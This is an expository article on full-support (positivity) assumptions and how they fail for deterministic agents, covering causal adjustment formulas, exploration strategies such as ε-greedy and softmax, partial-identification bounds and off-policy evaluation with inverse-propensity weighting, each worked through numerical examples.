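# Full-support assumptions in causal inference, learning and decision theory, and what fails when agents are deterministic

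## What does it mean to give every option a positive probability?

A full-support assumption is a condition in a theorem or method that every option under consideration has a probability above zero. Statisticians rely on it when they estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, and economists rely on it when they work out what a player should believe after a surprising move. An agent (a person, firm or program that chooses) that always does what it judges best breaks the assumption at every step, because it gives one action probability one and all the others probability zero. The assumption therefore limits which agents a result applies to, though it often looks like a technicality for avoiding division by zero.

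### Support, policies and conditional probability

A probability distribution divides a total probability of one among a set of possible outcomes. Its support is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero, and it has full support when that set contains every option under consideration. Full support therefore depends on the list of options as well as the distribution. For example, an ordinary die has full support on the numbers one to six but not on one to seven.

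An infinite list of options can have full support, for instance with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But the points on a line cannot all have positive probability, as Hájek (2003) shows with a short proof in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. If options exclude one another, at most n of them can each have a probability of 1/n or more. Every positive number is at least as large as some 1/n, so all the options with positive probability can be put in a list, and a line has too many points to list. An infinitely fine dart thrown at a line must land on some point, even if each point had probability zero, so probability zero does not mean impossible. This is also true of short lists. For example, a website that never shows a certain article could show it tomorrow.

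A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A deterministic policy assigns probability one to a single action in each situation and zero to all others.

The other basic notion is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The standard formula is a ratio:

$$P(X \mid Y) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } Y)}{P(Y)}, \qquad P(Y) > 0.$$

The proviso on the right matters. If Y has probability zero, the fraction is 0/0 and has no value.

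### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a website has room for one item on its front page and always shows item A, which 30% of visitors click. The owner wants to know what share of visitors would click item B, which the site has never shown. Whether that share is 10% or 90%, the records after 10,000 visits would be the same, with 10,000 showings of A, about 3,000 clicks, and nothing about B. More visits would not help the owner tell which is true as long as the site always shows A.

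The owner wants to know P(click | B shown), which is the probability that a visit shows B and gets a click, divided by the probability that it shows B. Under the site's policy both probabilities are zero, so the ratio is 0/0 whether B's click rate is 10% or 90%. If a random number generator shows B on 1% of visits, the ratio differs between the two cases. With a 10% click rate it is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and with a 90% click rate it is 0.009/0.01 = 0.9.

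Ten thousand visits then give about 100 showings of B. The standard error of a measured click rate, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a true rate p and n showings. It is largest when p is one half, so with 100 showings it is at most 0.05. The two possible rates for B, 10% and 90%, differ by 0.8, which is at least sixteen times the standard error. If B's rate is 10%, the experiment loses about 20 clicks out of 3,000. If it is 90%, the experiment gains about 60, and an owner who then switches to B gains about 6,000 more on every further 10,000 visits. The draw has to be random, because if the site showed B only to people who had searched for it, the 100 showings would measure the click rate of people who already wanted B.

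Hájek disputes that the ratio formula captures what conditional probability is, because some conditional probabilities have obvious values even though the condition has probability zero. A point chosen uniformly at random on a perfect sphere has probability zero of lying on the equator, but if it does, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is one half. He concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion and that unconditional probability should be derived from it. On that view, the owner may say that P(click | B shown) exists even if the site never shows B. But the owner still doesn't know its value, because item B has nothing comparable to the sphere's symmetry to determine it, and the records are consistent with both 0.1 and 0.9.

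### Exact zeros and near zeros

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. The click rate of B is not identifiable while the site always shows A. It becomes identifiable once a random draw gives B any positive probability, even one in a million, although estimating it precisely may then take a very large number of visits.

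| Probability of showing B | Expected showings in 10,000 visits | Visits needed for about 100 showings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 million |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 100 million |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

If the site shows B with probability 0.01%, there is a 37% chance that B never appears in 10,000 visits. The owner's file would then look like one from a site that never shows B. Waiting for more visits would eventually produce showings of B, unless its probability were exactly zero.

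Small probabilities also multiply when treatment has several stages. Dawid and Constantinou (2013), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, study treatments in which a doctor chooses each step based on the patient's history so far. They remark that even when every relevant history has a positive probability, good estimates may take "vast quantities" of data. If a doctor departs from the usual treatment with an independent probability of 1% at each of three appointments, on average only one patient in a million gets an unusual treatment all three times.

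*Causal assumptions*, Evans's Oxford course notes, distinguishes two grades of positivity, as the full-support assumption is called in causal inference. The weaker grade requires each person's chance of treatment to lie strictly between zero and one. Strict positivity requires that chance to stay above ε and below 1 − ε for some fixed ε > 0, which prevents it from getting arbitrarily close to zero in some groups. Statisticians often need strict positivity to control the variance of their estimates.

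When an option has probability exactly zero, more data won't reveal its effect, but an added assumption may. A continuous distribution of drug doses gives each exact dose probability zero. Dawid and Constantinou point out that one could change the expected response at a single dose to any value without contradicting that distribution. If the expected response varies continuously with the dose, however, neighbouring doses determine its value. Item B has no such neighbours unless the owner is willing to assume that it resembles A.

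### Which zeros matter for which question

Most questions require less than full support. The logging policy is the policy that produced the data, and the target policy is the one whose results we want to know. An owner who only wants to know how "always show A" will do next month can use records of "always show A" alone. The owner needs absolute continuity. A distribution Q is absolutely continuous with respect to a distribution P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Dawid and Constantinou define positivity this way, with P as the distribution that generated the observations and Q as the distribution under the strategy they want to evaluate.

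The condition requires the logging policy to cover the target policy's actions, but not the reverse. If the logging policy shows A on 99% of visits and B on 1%, the target policy "always show B" meets the condition because the records include some showings of B. If the two policies switch roles, the condition fails because the records contain no showings of A. The target policy can therefore be deterministic, but a deterministic logging policy fails the condition whenever the target policy would do something else. If the owner does not yet know which target policy will be of interest, a logging policy with full support is the safe choice, because on a finite list of actions it covers every possible target.

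### Three places where a zero can sit

So far, the zero has been a physical probability, a feature of the site that describes how often it takes an action. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran (2019) distinguishes physical probabilities from those that describe a state of information, such as a person's degree of belief. A zero probability of this second kind has different consequences.

An owner who gives the 90% world probability zero will still give it zero after B gets 90 clicks in 100 showings. Cromwell's rule is meant to prevent this. Data with full support cannot correct this belief. Conversely, an owner who gives each world probability one half but never shows B will stay at one half forever, because the records are equally probable in both worlds. One random showing of B would change this belief. A click is nine times as probable in the 90% world, so it would shift the odds from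 1:1 to 9:1. Zeros in belief can also come from learning. Hájek notes that anyone who learns that a die has landed on an odd number, and updates in the standard way, gives probability zero to an even one from then on.

A zero can also sit in an agent's belief about its own next action. Suppose a program chooses the front page, has access to its own code, and is certain that it will show A. To defend that choice it has to compare the clicks it expects from A with those it expects from B. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the value of an act a is

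$$V(a) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid a)\, V(a \wedge s),$$

where s runs over the possible states of the world and $V(a \wedge s)$ is the value of doing a in state s. Easwaran calls the terms p(s | a) "action probabilities" and observes that the theory needs them for every act open to the agent. For the act of showing B the ratio formula now puts a zero in the denominator, and the zero comes from the program's forecast about itself. Past records do not remove it: the program may have shown B a thousand times last year and still be certain that it will not do so today. Nor does being deterministic create this zero automatically, since a deterministic program that has not finished its calculation can be unsure of the result. The older theory of Leonard Savage avoids the ratio by using the plain probability p(s), at the price of assuming that the states do not depend on the act.

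### Why agents end up deterministic

Maximising expected value tends to make an agent deterministic, even when nothing else requires it. If A gets 0.3 clicks per visit and B gets 0.1, then showing A with probability p and B otherwise gets 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.2p clicks per visit on average, which is highest at p = 1. Randomising cannot do better with more actions either, because the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' values, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. If two actions tie for best, any mixture of them does as well as either one alone.

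The argument carries over to long sequences of choices. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. At the last step, each action has a value, and the agent can take the action with the largest. The agent can then use those final values to choose the same way at the step before, and so on back to the start. When the agent fully observes the state and the values of the separate steps add up, *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) therefore limits policies to those that map the current state and stage to a single action, with no loss of value.

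Partial observation can change this. Suppose a robot must reach a printer in the middle cell of a three-cell corridor, starting from one of the two ends, which look alike to it. If the robot has no memory and its rule is "go left", it reaches the printer in one step from the right-hand end but pushes against the wall forever from the left-hand end. The rule "go right" fails from the right-hand end. A robot that flips a coin at each step needs two steps on average from either end. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a printer-seeking agent that takes an infinite number of steps on average under any deterministic memoryless policy. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov* (2015) contains a case in which the best memoryless policy chooses uniformly at random.

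An agent needs chance, though, only where its information is ambiguous. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that any memoryless policy can be made deterministic, without losing value, on every observation that only one state can produce. A robot that remembered bumping into the wall would not need chance either, because it could turn round. Even partial observation does not always require randomness. *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial observation* (2026) treats a physical system that is only partly observed, and still finds a deterministic optimal policy, because the expected cost at each step is linear in the policy's probabilities.

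### Keeping every probability above zero

These results take the values of the actions as known. An agent that has to learn them faces the website owner's problem: if it always takes the action that looks best, it gathers no evidence about the others. Exploration means taking actions other than the one that looks best, usually with a small probability. The simplest method in Poole and Mackworth's (2023) textbook chapter, *Exploration and Exploitation*, is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. If the random pick is uniform over k actions, each has a probability of at least ε/k. To show B on 1% of visits, the site would set ε to 2%, because half of its random picks would be A.

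An ε-greedy agent tries a hopeless action as often as a promising runner-up. Softmax selection instead ties the probability of an action to its estimated value Q(a):

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Poole and Mackworth calculate that at a temperature of 1, an action worth two units less than another is chosen about 14% as often. If those are the only two actions, it is chosen about 12% of the time. As τ approaches zero, the best action's probability approaches 1, but at any temperature above zero every action has a positive probability.

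That probability can be tiny, however. Suppose the site estimates 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. At τ = 0.1 it would show B on about 12% of visits, and at τ = 0.02 on about one visit in 22,000. Both settings have full support, but at the lower temperature B would probably not appear at all in 10,000 visits. Unlike softmax, the ε-greedy rule gives every option a minimum probability that does not depend on the estimates.

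An agent can also explore without randomizing. The upper-confidence-bound rule adds to each action's estimated value a bonus that is larger for actions the agent has seldom tried, then takes the action with the highest total. With a suitable bonus and a fixed tie-breaking rule, the agent returns to B from time to time, although its choice at every visit is deterministic. Its records therefore include visits where it showed B, and the owner can learn from them. But given the history up to any one visit, the item shown had probability one and the other had probability zero, so a method that requires a positive probability for each item at each decision cannot use these records unless it is modified.

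## Can the effect of an action be computed if some people never receive it?

Doctors choose treatments for their own reasons rather than at random. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that uses records of such choices to estimate what a treatment would do. It can correct for many of the reasons behind the choices if similar patients sometimes got different treatments. If doctors never gave a drug to a certain kind of patient, the usual formula is undefined for those patients, and the analyst has to accept a range of answers, ask a different question or add an assumption.

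### Seeing and doing

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Mild patients recover 90% of the time with a drug and 80% without it, and severe patients recover 50% of the time with it and 30% without it. The drug helps both groups. But if doctors give it to 10% of mild patients and 90% of severe ones, only 54% of treated patients recover, compared with 75% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients are severely ill. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

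A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here arrows run from severity Z to treatment X and recovery Y, and from X to Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish intervening from observing. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among patients who got treatment x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if everyone got x regardless of severity, which corresponds to deleting the arrow from Z to X.

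The adjustment formula computes the effect of doing from what the records show:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P(z \mid do(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P(z) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line splits the patients by severity. The middle line holds because giving someone a drug does not change how ill they were beforehand. The bottom line replaces doing x with observing x, which is valid if equally ill patients who got the drug are otherwise comparable to those who did not. In the example, the formula gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% if everyone gets the drug and 55% if nobody does. The formula works for any set of variables Z that meets Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that Z contain no effects of the treatment and that it block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with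 an arrow into the treatment.

The bottom line is also where positivity comes in. Written out in full, its first factor is

$$P(y \mid x, z) = \frac{P(x, y, z)}{P(x \mid z)\,P(z)},$$

which is 0/0 if patients with severity z exist but never get x. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, state the exact condition: for every z, either P(z) = 0 or P(x | z) > 0. A group that doesn't exist does no harm, since its term drops out of the sum. As with any target policy, only the treatment to be evaluated needs support, so predicting what happens if everyone gets the drug requires no untreated patients.

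A doctor who follows a fixed rule makes this condition hard to meet. If the records contain everything the rule depends on, then all the patients in each group got the same treatment, and positivity fails in every group. If the records leave something out, a group may contain both treated and untreated patients, but the missing information may be a confounder. It is harmless only if it affects the outcome through the treatment alone, as might be true of which doctor was on duty. The problem is milder when treatment choices are less rigid. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* that adding variables to Z may control confounding better but make positivity harder to satisfy.

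With continuous variables, the adjustment formula can return a wrong answer without any visible division by zero. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (Chen, 2026) gives an example that can be read as a doctor setting each dose equal to a severity score. The score has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is dose plus severity plus independent noise of variance 1. If everyone got a dose of 1, the outcome would have mean 1 and variance 2. But dose and severity are always equal in the records, so "twice the dose" fits them as well as "dose plus severity" does. An analyst who puts "twice the dose" into the formula predicts a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The graph meets the back-door criterion and severity is recorded, but the analyst cannot use these records to separate the effect of severity from that of the dose.

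### Structural and chance violations

A cell in a data table can be empty for two reasons. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic violations, in which some kind of person could not have received the treatment, from stochastic violations, in which such people could have but none in the sample did. Calling these structural and chance violations, respectively, avoids confusion with deterministic policies.

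Estimating the effect of pregnancy on heart disease among everyone living in the United States involves a structural violation, because many residents cannot become pregnant. Penicillin for patients with a known allergy is a less clear case. Some of these patients may be given it by mistake, so the probability of treatment is not exactly zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count the violation as structural. They leave it to subject-matter experts to judge whether anyone needs to know the effect in such patients.

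They illustrate the distinction with a sample of 246 people in four groups, defined by two confounders. The outcome could be, say, a relapse.

| Group | Relapses among treated | Relapses among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 17 | 18 of 50 |
| 2 | 9 of 38 | 11 of 26 |
| 3 | 15 of 75 | 11 of 25 |
| 4 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 0 |

Everyone in group 4 got the treatment. Perhaps such people always get it, or perhaps 1% of them go without it and the sample missed them. An empty cell is likely even in the second case, although Zivich and colleagues call such a sample "unlucky". Fifteen people who each have a 1% chance of going untreated will all be treated with probability 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. The analyst cannot tell from the table which explanation is right, and so has to know how people came to be treated.

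The reason for a violation matters because some repairs work only when it occurs by chance. More data will eventually fill a cell that is empty by chance, as with the rarely shown website item, but not if a confounder is continuous, because some exact ages, for example, will always have too few people. A statistical model can also fill the gap using data from other groups. For instance, a logistic regression can estimate group 4's chance of treatment by assuming that the two confounders act separately on the log-odds. More flexible methods need restrictions too. Zivich and colleagues describe applying a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the same table. When each final branch had to hold at least ten people, the forest gave estimates close to the logistic regression's. With a minimum of five, it could estimate a probability of zero for one of the treatments, and the calculation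 then divided by zero.

A model will also produce an estimate when the violation is structural, but no sample from that population, however large, would be enough to check it. Repairs for structural violations also work for chance violations.

### Two models that disagree only about what never happens

Positivity matters even when nothing confounds the treatment. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two binary treatments, X₁ and X₂, which affect binary outcomes Y₁ and Y₂ respectively. A hidden fair coin, U₁, determines both treatments, so X₁ = X₂ = U₁. Another hidden fair coin, U₂, influences both outcomes but neither treatment.

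Two models fit this graph:

- In Model 1, Y₁ equals U₂ with probability 1/3 whatever the treatments are. Y₂ equals U₂ with probability 1/3 if X₂ = 0 and 2/3 if X₂ = 1.
- In Model 2, Y₁ equals U₂ with probability 2/3 if X₁ = 0 and 1/3 if X₁ = 1. Y₂ equals U₂ with probability 2/3 whatever the treatments are.

Now suppose someone sets X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1. In Model 1, Y₁ then equals the coin U₂ with probability 1/3 and Y₂ equals it with probability 2/3. Both outcomes are 0 if the coin is 0 and both equal it, or if the coin is 1 and both differ from it:

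$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac29.$$

In Model 2, both outcomes equal the coin with probability 2/3, which gives

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac{5}{18}.$$

The paper prints 4/9 and 5/9 for these two probabilities, omitting the factor of 1/2 for the coin U₂. The printed values are the probabilities that the two outcomes are equal, whether both are 0 or both are 1. The models give different probabilities with or without the factor, so the argument is still valid.

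| X₁, X₂ | Share of records | P(both outcomes 0), Model 1 | P(both outcomes 0), Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 5/18 | 5/18 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2/9 | 5/18 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 5/18 | 2/9 |

The models agree in every row that can occur in the records. In those rows, they also agree on the other three pairs of outcomes, because swapping 0 and 1 in both outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Model 1 only X₂ affects how often the outcomes are equal, and in Model 2 only X₁ does. Since the treatments always have the same value, an analyst cannot determine from any amount of data which one is responsible. Each treatment alone has full support, with probability 1/2 for each value, so an analyst who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

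Kivva and colleagues used the example to correct an earlier result. Lee and others had published an algorithm in 2019 that reads a causal graph and reports whether the available data determine an effect. For this graph it reports that they do, and returns

$$P(y_1 \mid x_1, x_2)\,P(y_2 \mid y_1, x_1, x_2),$$

which is undefined for X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1. So the algorithm is unsound without positivity: it calls an effect identifiable when it is not. Adding positivity as an assumption would not have been enough to save the original paper. Its proof that the algorithm finds every identifiable effect relied on models in which some observed variable is always zero, and positivity rules those models out. Kivva and colleagues therefore wrote a new algorithm and proof. Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects*, found the same gap in two later papers on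 effects within subgroups, and closed it in the same way.

### Conditions weaker than full support

Requiring every combination of all the variables to have positive probability would prevent this failure, but most calculations need far less. Hwang and colleagues worked out a sufficient condition for each of the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus, which are used to rewrite an expression that contains do using only ordinary probabilities. In the table, a subscript marks an intervention, so $P_x(y)$ means P(y | do(x)).

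| Rule | Rewriting it allows | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add or drop an observation z | $P_x(y \mid z, w) = P_x(y \mid w)$ | $P_x(z, w) > 0$ |
| 2. Exchange doing z for observing z | $P_{x,z}(y \mid w) = P_x(y \mid z, w)$ | $P_x(z, w) > 0$ |
| 3. Add or drop an action z | $P_{x,z}(y \mid w) = P_x(y \mid w)$ | $P_x(w) > 0$ |

Each rule also requires the graph, with x removed, to imply that y is independent of z given w. Rule 2 also deletes the arrows out of z before this check, and Rule 3 deletes the arrows into those parts of z that are not causes of w.

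A deterministic chooser blocks Rule 2 more often than the other rules. Rule 2 justifies the last line of the adjustment formula, where observed treatment replaces an intervention, and it requires that someone received the treatment. Rule 3 applies even when z has probability zero. If the graph implies that a pill's colour has no effect on recovery, an analyst can predict the results of a purple pill that nobody has ever taken.

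A derivation is valid if the data meet the conditions of all its steps. Two derivations of the same effect can therefore have different conditions, even if they give the same answer under full support. Suppose people's district affects their health only through their income, and one of three districts has no clinic, so nobody there gets the treatment. Adjusting for district therefore fails, but adjusting for income works as long as every income level includes some people from a district with a clinic.

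The difference is larger between the back-door formula and Pearl's front-door formula, which applies when the treatment affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable M:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', m)\,P(x').$$

The effect can be computed here if some people received x and every value of M that can follow x also occurs under every other treatment in the records. Suppose, for example, that a vitamin supplement X affects bone health Y only by raising the level M of the vitamin in the blood. Frailty affects both who gets the supplement and bone health, but not the blood level directly. People are equally likely to have frailty 0, 1 or 2. Doctors never give the supplement to people with frailty 0, and give it to half of the others. The level is high in 90% of people who take the supplement and 30% of those who don't. The chance of a poor bone scan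 is 0.2, plus 0.5 if the level is high, plus 0.1 for each point of frailty, so the supplement is harmful in this example.

The back-door formula fails because nobody with frailty 0 takes the supplement. The front-door formula still works, and it doesn't require data on frailty. Among people with a high level, 85% of takers and 77.5% of non-takers have a poor scan. One third of all people are takers, so the formula's inner sum for a high level is 80%. The same calculation for a low level gives 30%. If everyone took the supplement, the rate of poor scans would therefore be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. This matches the true rate, which is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.75 because average frailty is 1. The formula works because some people with frailty 0 have high levels without taking the supplement, so the data include scans from which the effect of a high level on such people can be estimated.

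If instead everyone who took the supplement had a high level and nobody else did, the front-door formula would fail, because it requires scans of non-takers with high levels and there would be none. The back-door formula would still work as long as doctors gave the supplement to some, but not all, people at each level of frailty. A deterministic link can make one formula unusable but not another, and a known functional dependency can even help identify an effect. Hwang and colleagues describe an algorithm that returns a formula and a condition that is sufficient for it to be valid. The condition may not be necessary, so the data may still determine the effect when the condition fails.

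### Accepting a range of answers

Even if no formula gives the effect, the data may still limit what it can be. Suppose a quarter of patients never get a treatment, and the others would score 0.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, if all of them got it. If everyone were treated, the overall average would be at least 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, reached if the never-treated quarter all scored 0, and at most 0.525 + 0.25 = 0.775, reached if they all scored 1. The width of this range equals the share of patients who never get the treatment.

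*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) extends this to the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the range of possible differences is as wide as the share of people who never get the treatment plus the share who always get it. In the table of relapses, treating everyone would give a relapse rate of 28.4%. Treating no one would give a rate between 38.7% and 44.8%, depending on how often group 4 would relapse without treatment. Leaving sampling error aside, the treatment lowers the relapse rate by between 10.3 and 16.4 percentage points.

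Older bounds, which Charles Manski and James Robins derived independently around 1990, also allow for unmeasured confounders and always include an effect of zero. The bounds of Susmann and colleagues can exclude zero because they assume that the analyst has measured all the confounders. They lose this advantage if treatment choices are fully deterministic. For example, if doctors treat every severely ill patient and no mildly ill one, the unsupported shares add up to one, and the range is as wide as it would be with unmeasured confounders.

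Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst treat very small probabilities as zero. This widens the range, but it removes the noisy estimates that come from a few unusual patients. In their simulations, which included groups with very few treated or untreated people, the resulting intervals were narrower than conventional ones and contained the true effect more often.

### Changing the population or the policy

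Trimming drops the people whose chance of treatment is too close to zero or one. In the relapse data this removes group 4, and the treatment lowers the relapse rate among the remaining 231 people by 14.0 points. Overlap weights make the cut gradual by counting each treated person in proportion to their chance of not being treated, and each untreated person in proportion to their chance of being treated. A group with a 50% chance of treatment then counts most on average per person, and a group with a chance of zero or one doesn't count at all. In the same data, these weights give a reduction of 14.3 points. *Causal inference in the absence of positivity* (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2024) compares overlap weights with three similar schemes.

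These figures are precise because they leave out the people for whom the data can't show the effect. A health service that has to decide about everyone still doesn't know what would happen to group 4. With two confounders, the remaining population is easy to describe as "everyone except group 4", but Susmann and colleagues point out that it can be hard to interpret when there are many confounders.

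Another option is to keep the whole population and evaluate a policy that never requires an unsupported treatment. In the relapse data, withholding the treatment from groups 1 to 3 and continuing it in group 4 would give a relapse rate of 41.5%. Zivich and colleagues suggest a plan of this kind, but their published version withholds the treatment from group 4 and gives it to everyone else. That policy cannot be evaluated from these data if people in group 4 are always treated.

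Incremental propensity policies, which Edward Kennedy proposed in 2019, avoid the problem automatically. They multiply everyone's existing odds of treatment by a number δ. If π is a person's current probability of treatment, the new probability is

$$\frac{\delta\pi}{\delta\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

With δ = 2, a probability of 10% becomes 18% and one of 50% becomes 67%, while probabilities of zero and one don't change. The policy therefore never gives a treatment to a person who had no chance of getting it. Inverse-probability weights also stay bounded, because their denominator, δπ + 1 − π, always lies between 1 and δ. Halving the odds of treatment in the relapse data (δ = 1/2) would raise the relapse rate from 31.7% to 33.8%. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2024), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, let δ vary from person to person and search for the policy with the best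 results, within a budget if necessary.

The method needs no positivity assumption, but it gives no information about the effect of treatment on people whose treatment never varies. If every π is zero or one, multiplying the odds changes nobody's treatment, so the new policy is identical to the old one. Zivich and colleagues note that, for such alternatives in general, the data identify only the average outcome under the existing policy unless some group had a real chance of either treatment.

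### Assumptions about the outcomes

An analyst who observes only a deterministic agent's choices has to make assumptions about the outcomes to learn the effects of other policies. Regression discontinuity designs rely on such an assumption. Suppose a university gives a scholarship only to applicants who score at least 80 on a test. At each score, either everyone or no one receives the scholarship, so positivity fails everywhere. But if later income would vary smoothly with the score in the absence of scholarships, comparing the incomes of people just above and just below 80 shows the effect of a scholarship near that score.

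Learning the average effect over all scores takes a stronger assumption. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition. Whenever two accounts of how people would do with the treatment fit the analyst's assumptions but imply different average outcomes, they must also differ in something observable in the data, either the make-up of the population or the outcomes of the people who got the treatment. Suppose the analyst assumes that average income with a scholarship is a straight line in the test score. Two lines that agree for all scores above 80 also agree below it, so the winners' incomes determine what the losers would have earned on average with a scholarship. If any curve is allowed, two curves can agree above 80 and differ below it, and the condition fails.

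A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single answer. Koo and colleagues study modified treatment policies, which change each person's existing treatment by a common rule, such as cutting everyone's pesticide exposure by 20%. The rule can produce combinations of exposures that nobody in the data has. Earlier methods often changed the rule to avoid such combinations, but Koo and colleagues keep it and assume that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two combinations. They can then bound the average outcome at a new combination using the nearest well-supported one. For example, if 30% of people at the well-supported combination have high blood pressure, L is 15 percentage points per standard deviation, and the new combination is 0.4 standard deviations away, the rate at the new combination is between 24% and 36%.

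In simulations by Koo and colleagues, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 60% of the time, in a design where the policy pushed one exposure below its lowest possible value. Intervals based on the bounds contained it at least 95% of the time in every setting reported. Their coverage depends on L, which cannot be verified from the data outside the supported region. When L was set to a quarter of its correct value, average coverage fell to 93%.

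They also applied the method to 259 women in a California study of seven classes of pesticide and later high blood pressure. Cutting all seven exposures by the same percentage, even by 20%, kept at least 97% of the new combinations within the supported region. But the exposures are strongly correlated, so cutting only neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, produced unusual mixtures. A 5% cut moved a quarter of the combinations outside the region, and a 20% cut nearly half. The standard method found a protective effect for every size of cut. With L at 15 points per standard deviation, the bounds included zero for cuts of 5% or more, so the apparent benefit of those cuts depended on extrapolation.

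## What can the records of a deterministic policy say about a different one?

A website that wants to replace its recommendation policy can run a trial, but a trial costs money and exposes visitors to a policy that may be worse. Off-policy evaluation tries to predict the result from records the site already has. The usual method gives each record more or less weight, so that together they resemble what the new policy would have produced. If the old policy was deterministic, the site has no records of the new policy's choices wherever the two policies disagree, so it has nothing to reweight in those cases. The method still returns an estimate, and more data from the old policy will not correct the error.

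### Reweighting the records

Let π₀ be the logging policy and π the target policy. A context x is whatever the policy knows about a visitor, and q(x, a) is the average reward of action a in that context. The value of the target policy is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)\Big].$$

The logging policy's probability of an action is called its propensity. The inverse-propensity estimator multiplies each recorded reward by an importance weight, which is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by its propensity, and takes the average over n records:

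$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

If the new policy would take an action twice as often as the old one did, each record of that action counts double. The estimator's expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid x)>0} \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid x)>0} \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big].$$

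The logging probability can be cancelled in the second step because it is above zero for every action in the sum. The sum omits actions with a logging probability of zero, since no record contains them. The result therefore equals V(π) for all possible rewards only if the target policy never takes those actions either. This is the absolute continuity condition again, which this field calls common support.

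*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) allows the logging policy to change as it learns, but requires the support condition to hold in every round and after every possible history. An upper-confidence-bound agent does not meet this requirement because its choice in each round is deterministic.

### A wrong answer with a small standard error

Suppose again that the website always shows item A, which 30% of visitors click, and that 90% would click item B. The target policy flips a fair coin between them, so its true value is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 clicks per visit. Every record shows A and has a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the estimate converges to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The missing 0.45 is B's contribution, 0.5 × 0.9. The owner sees no error, because the computer never divides by zero. As *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) points out, the denominator is always the probability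 of an action that the logging policy took.

In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove that, in general, the estimator leaves out exactly the reward that the target policy would earn from unsupported actions, which amounts to counting their reward as zero. The harm depends on the reward scale. If the owner scores a click as 0 and a missed click as −1, the coin-flip policy is worth −0.4 but the estimate is −0.35, which is too high. "Always show B" and "always show C", where C is an item that nobody would click, both get an estimate of 0, the best possible score.

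This matters most when a program searches for the policy with the best estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are unsupported and each would earn −1, the estimator leaves out their −0.6 and scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. The search may then return the bad policy, even with unlimited data.

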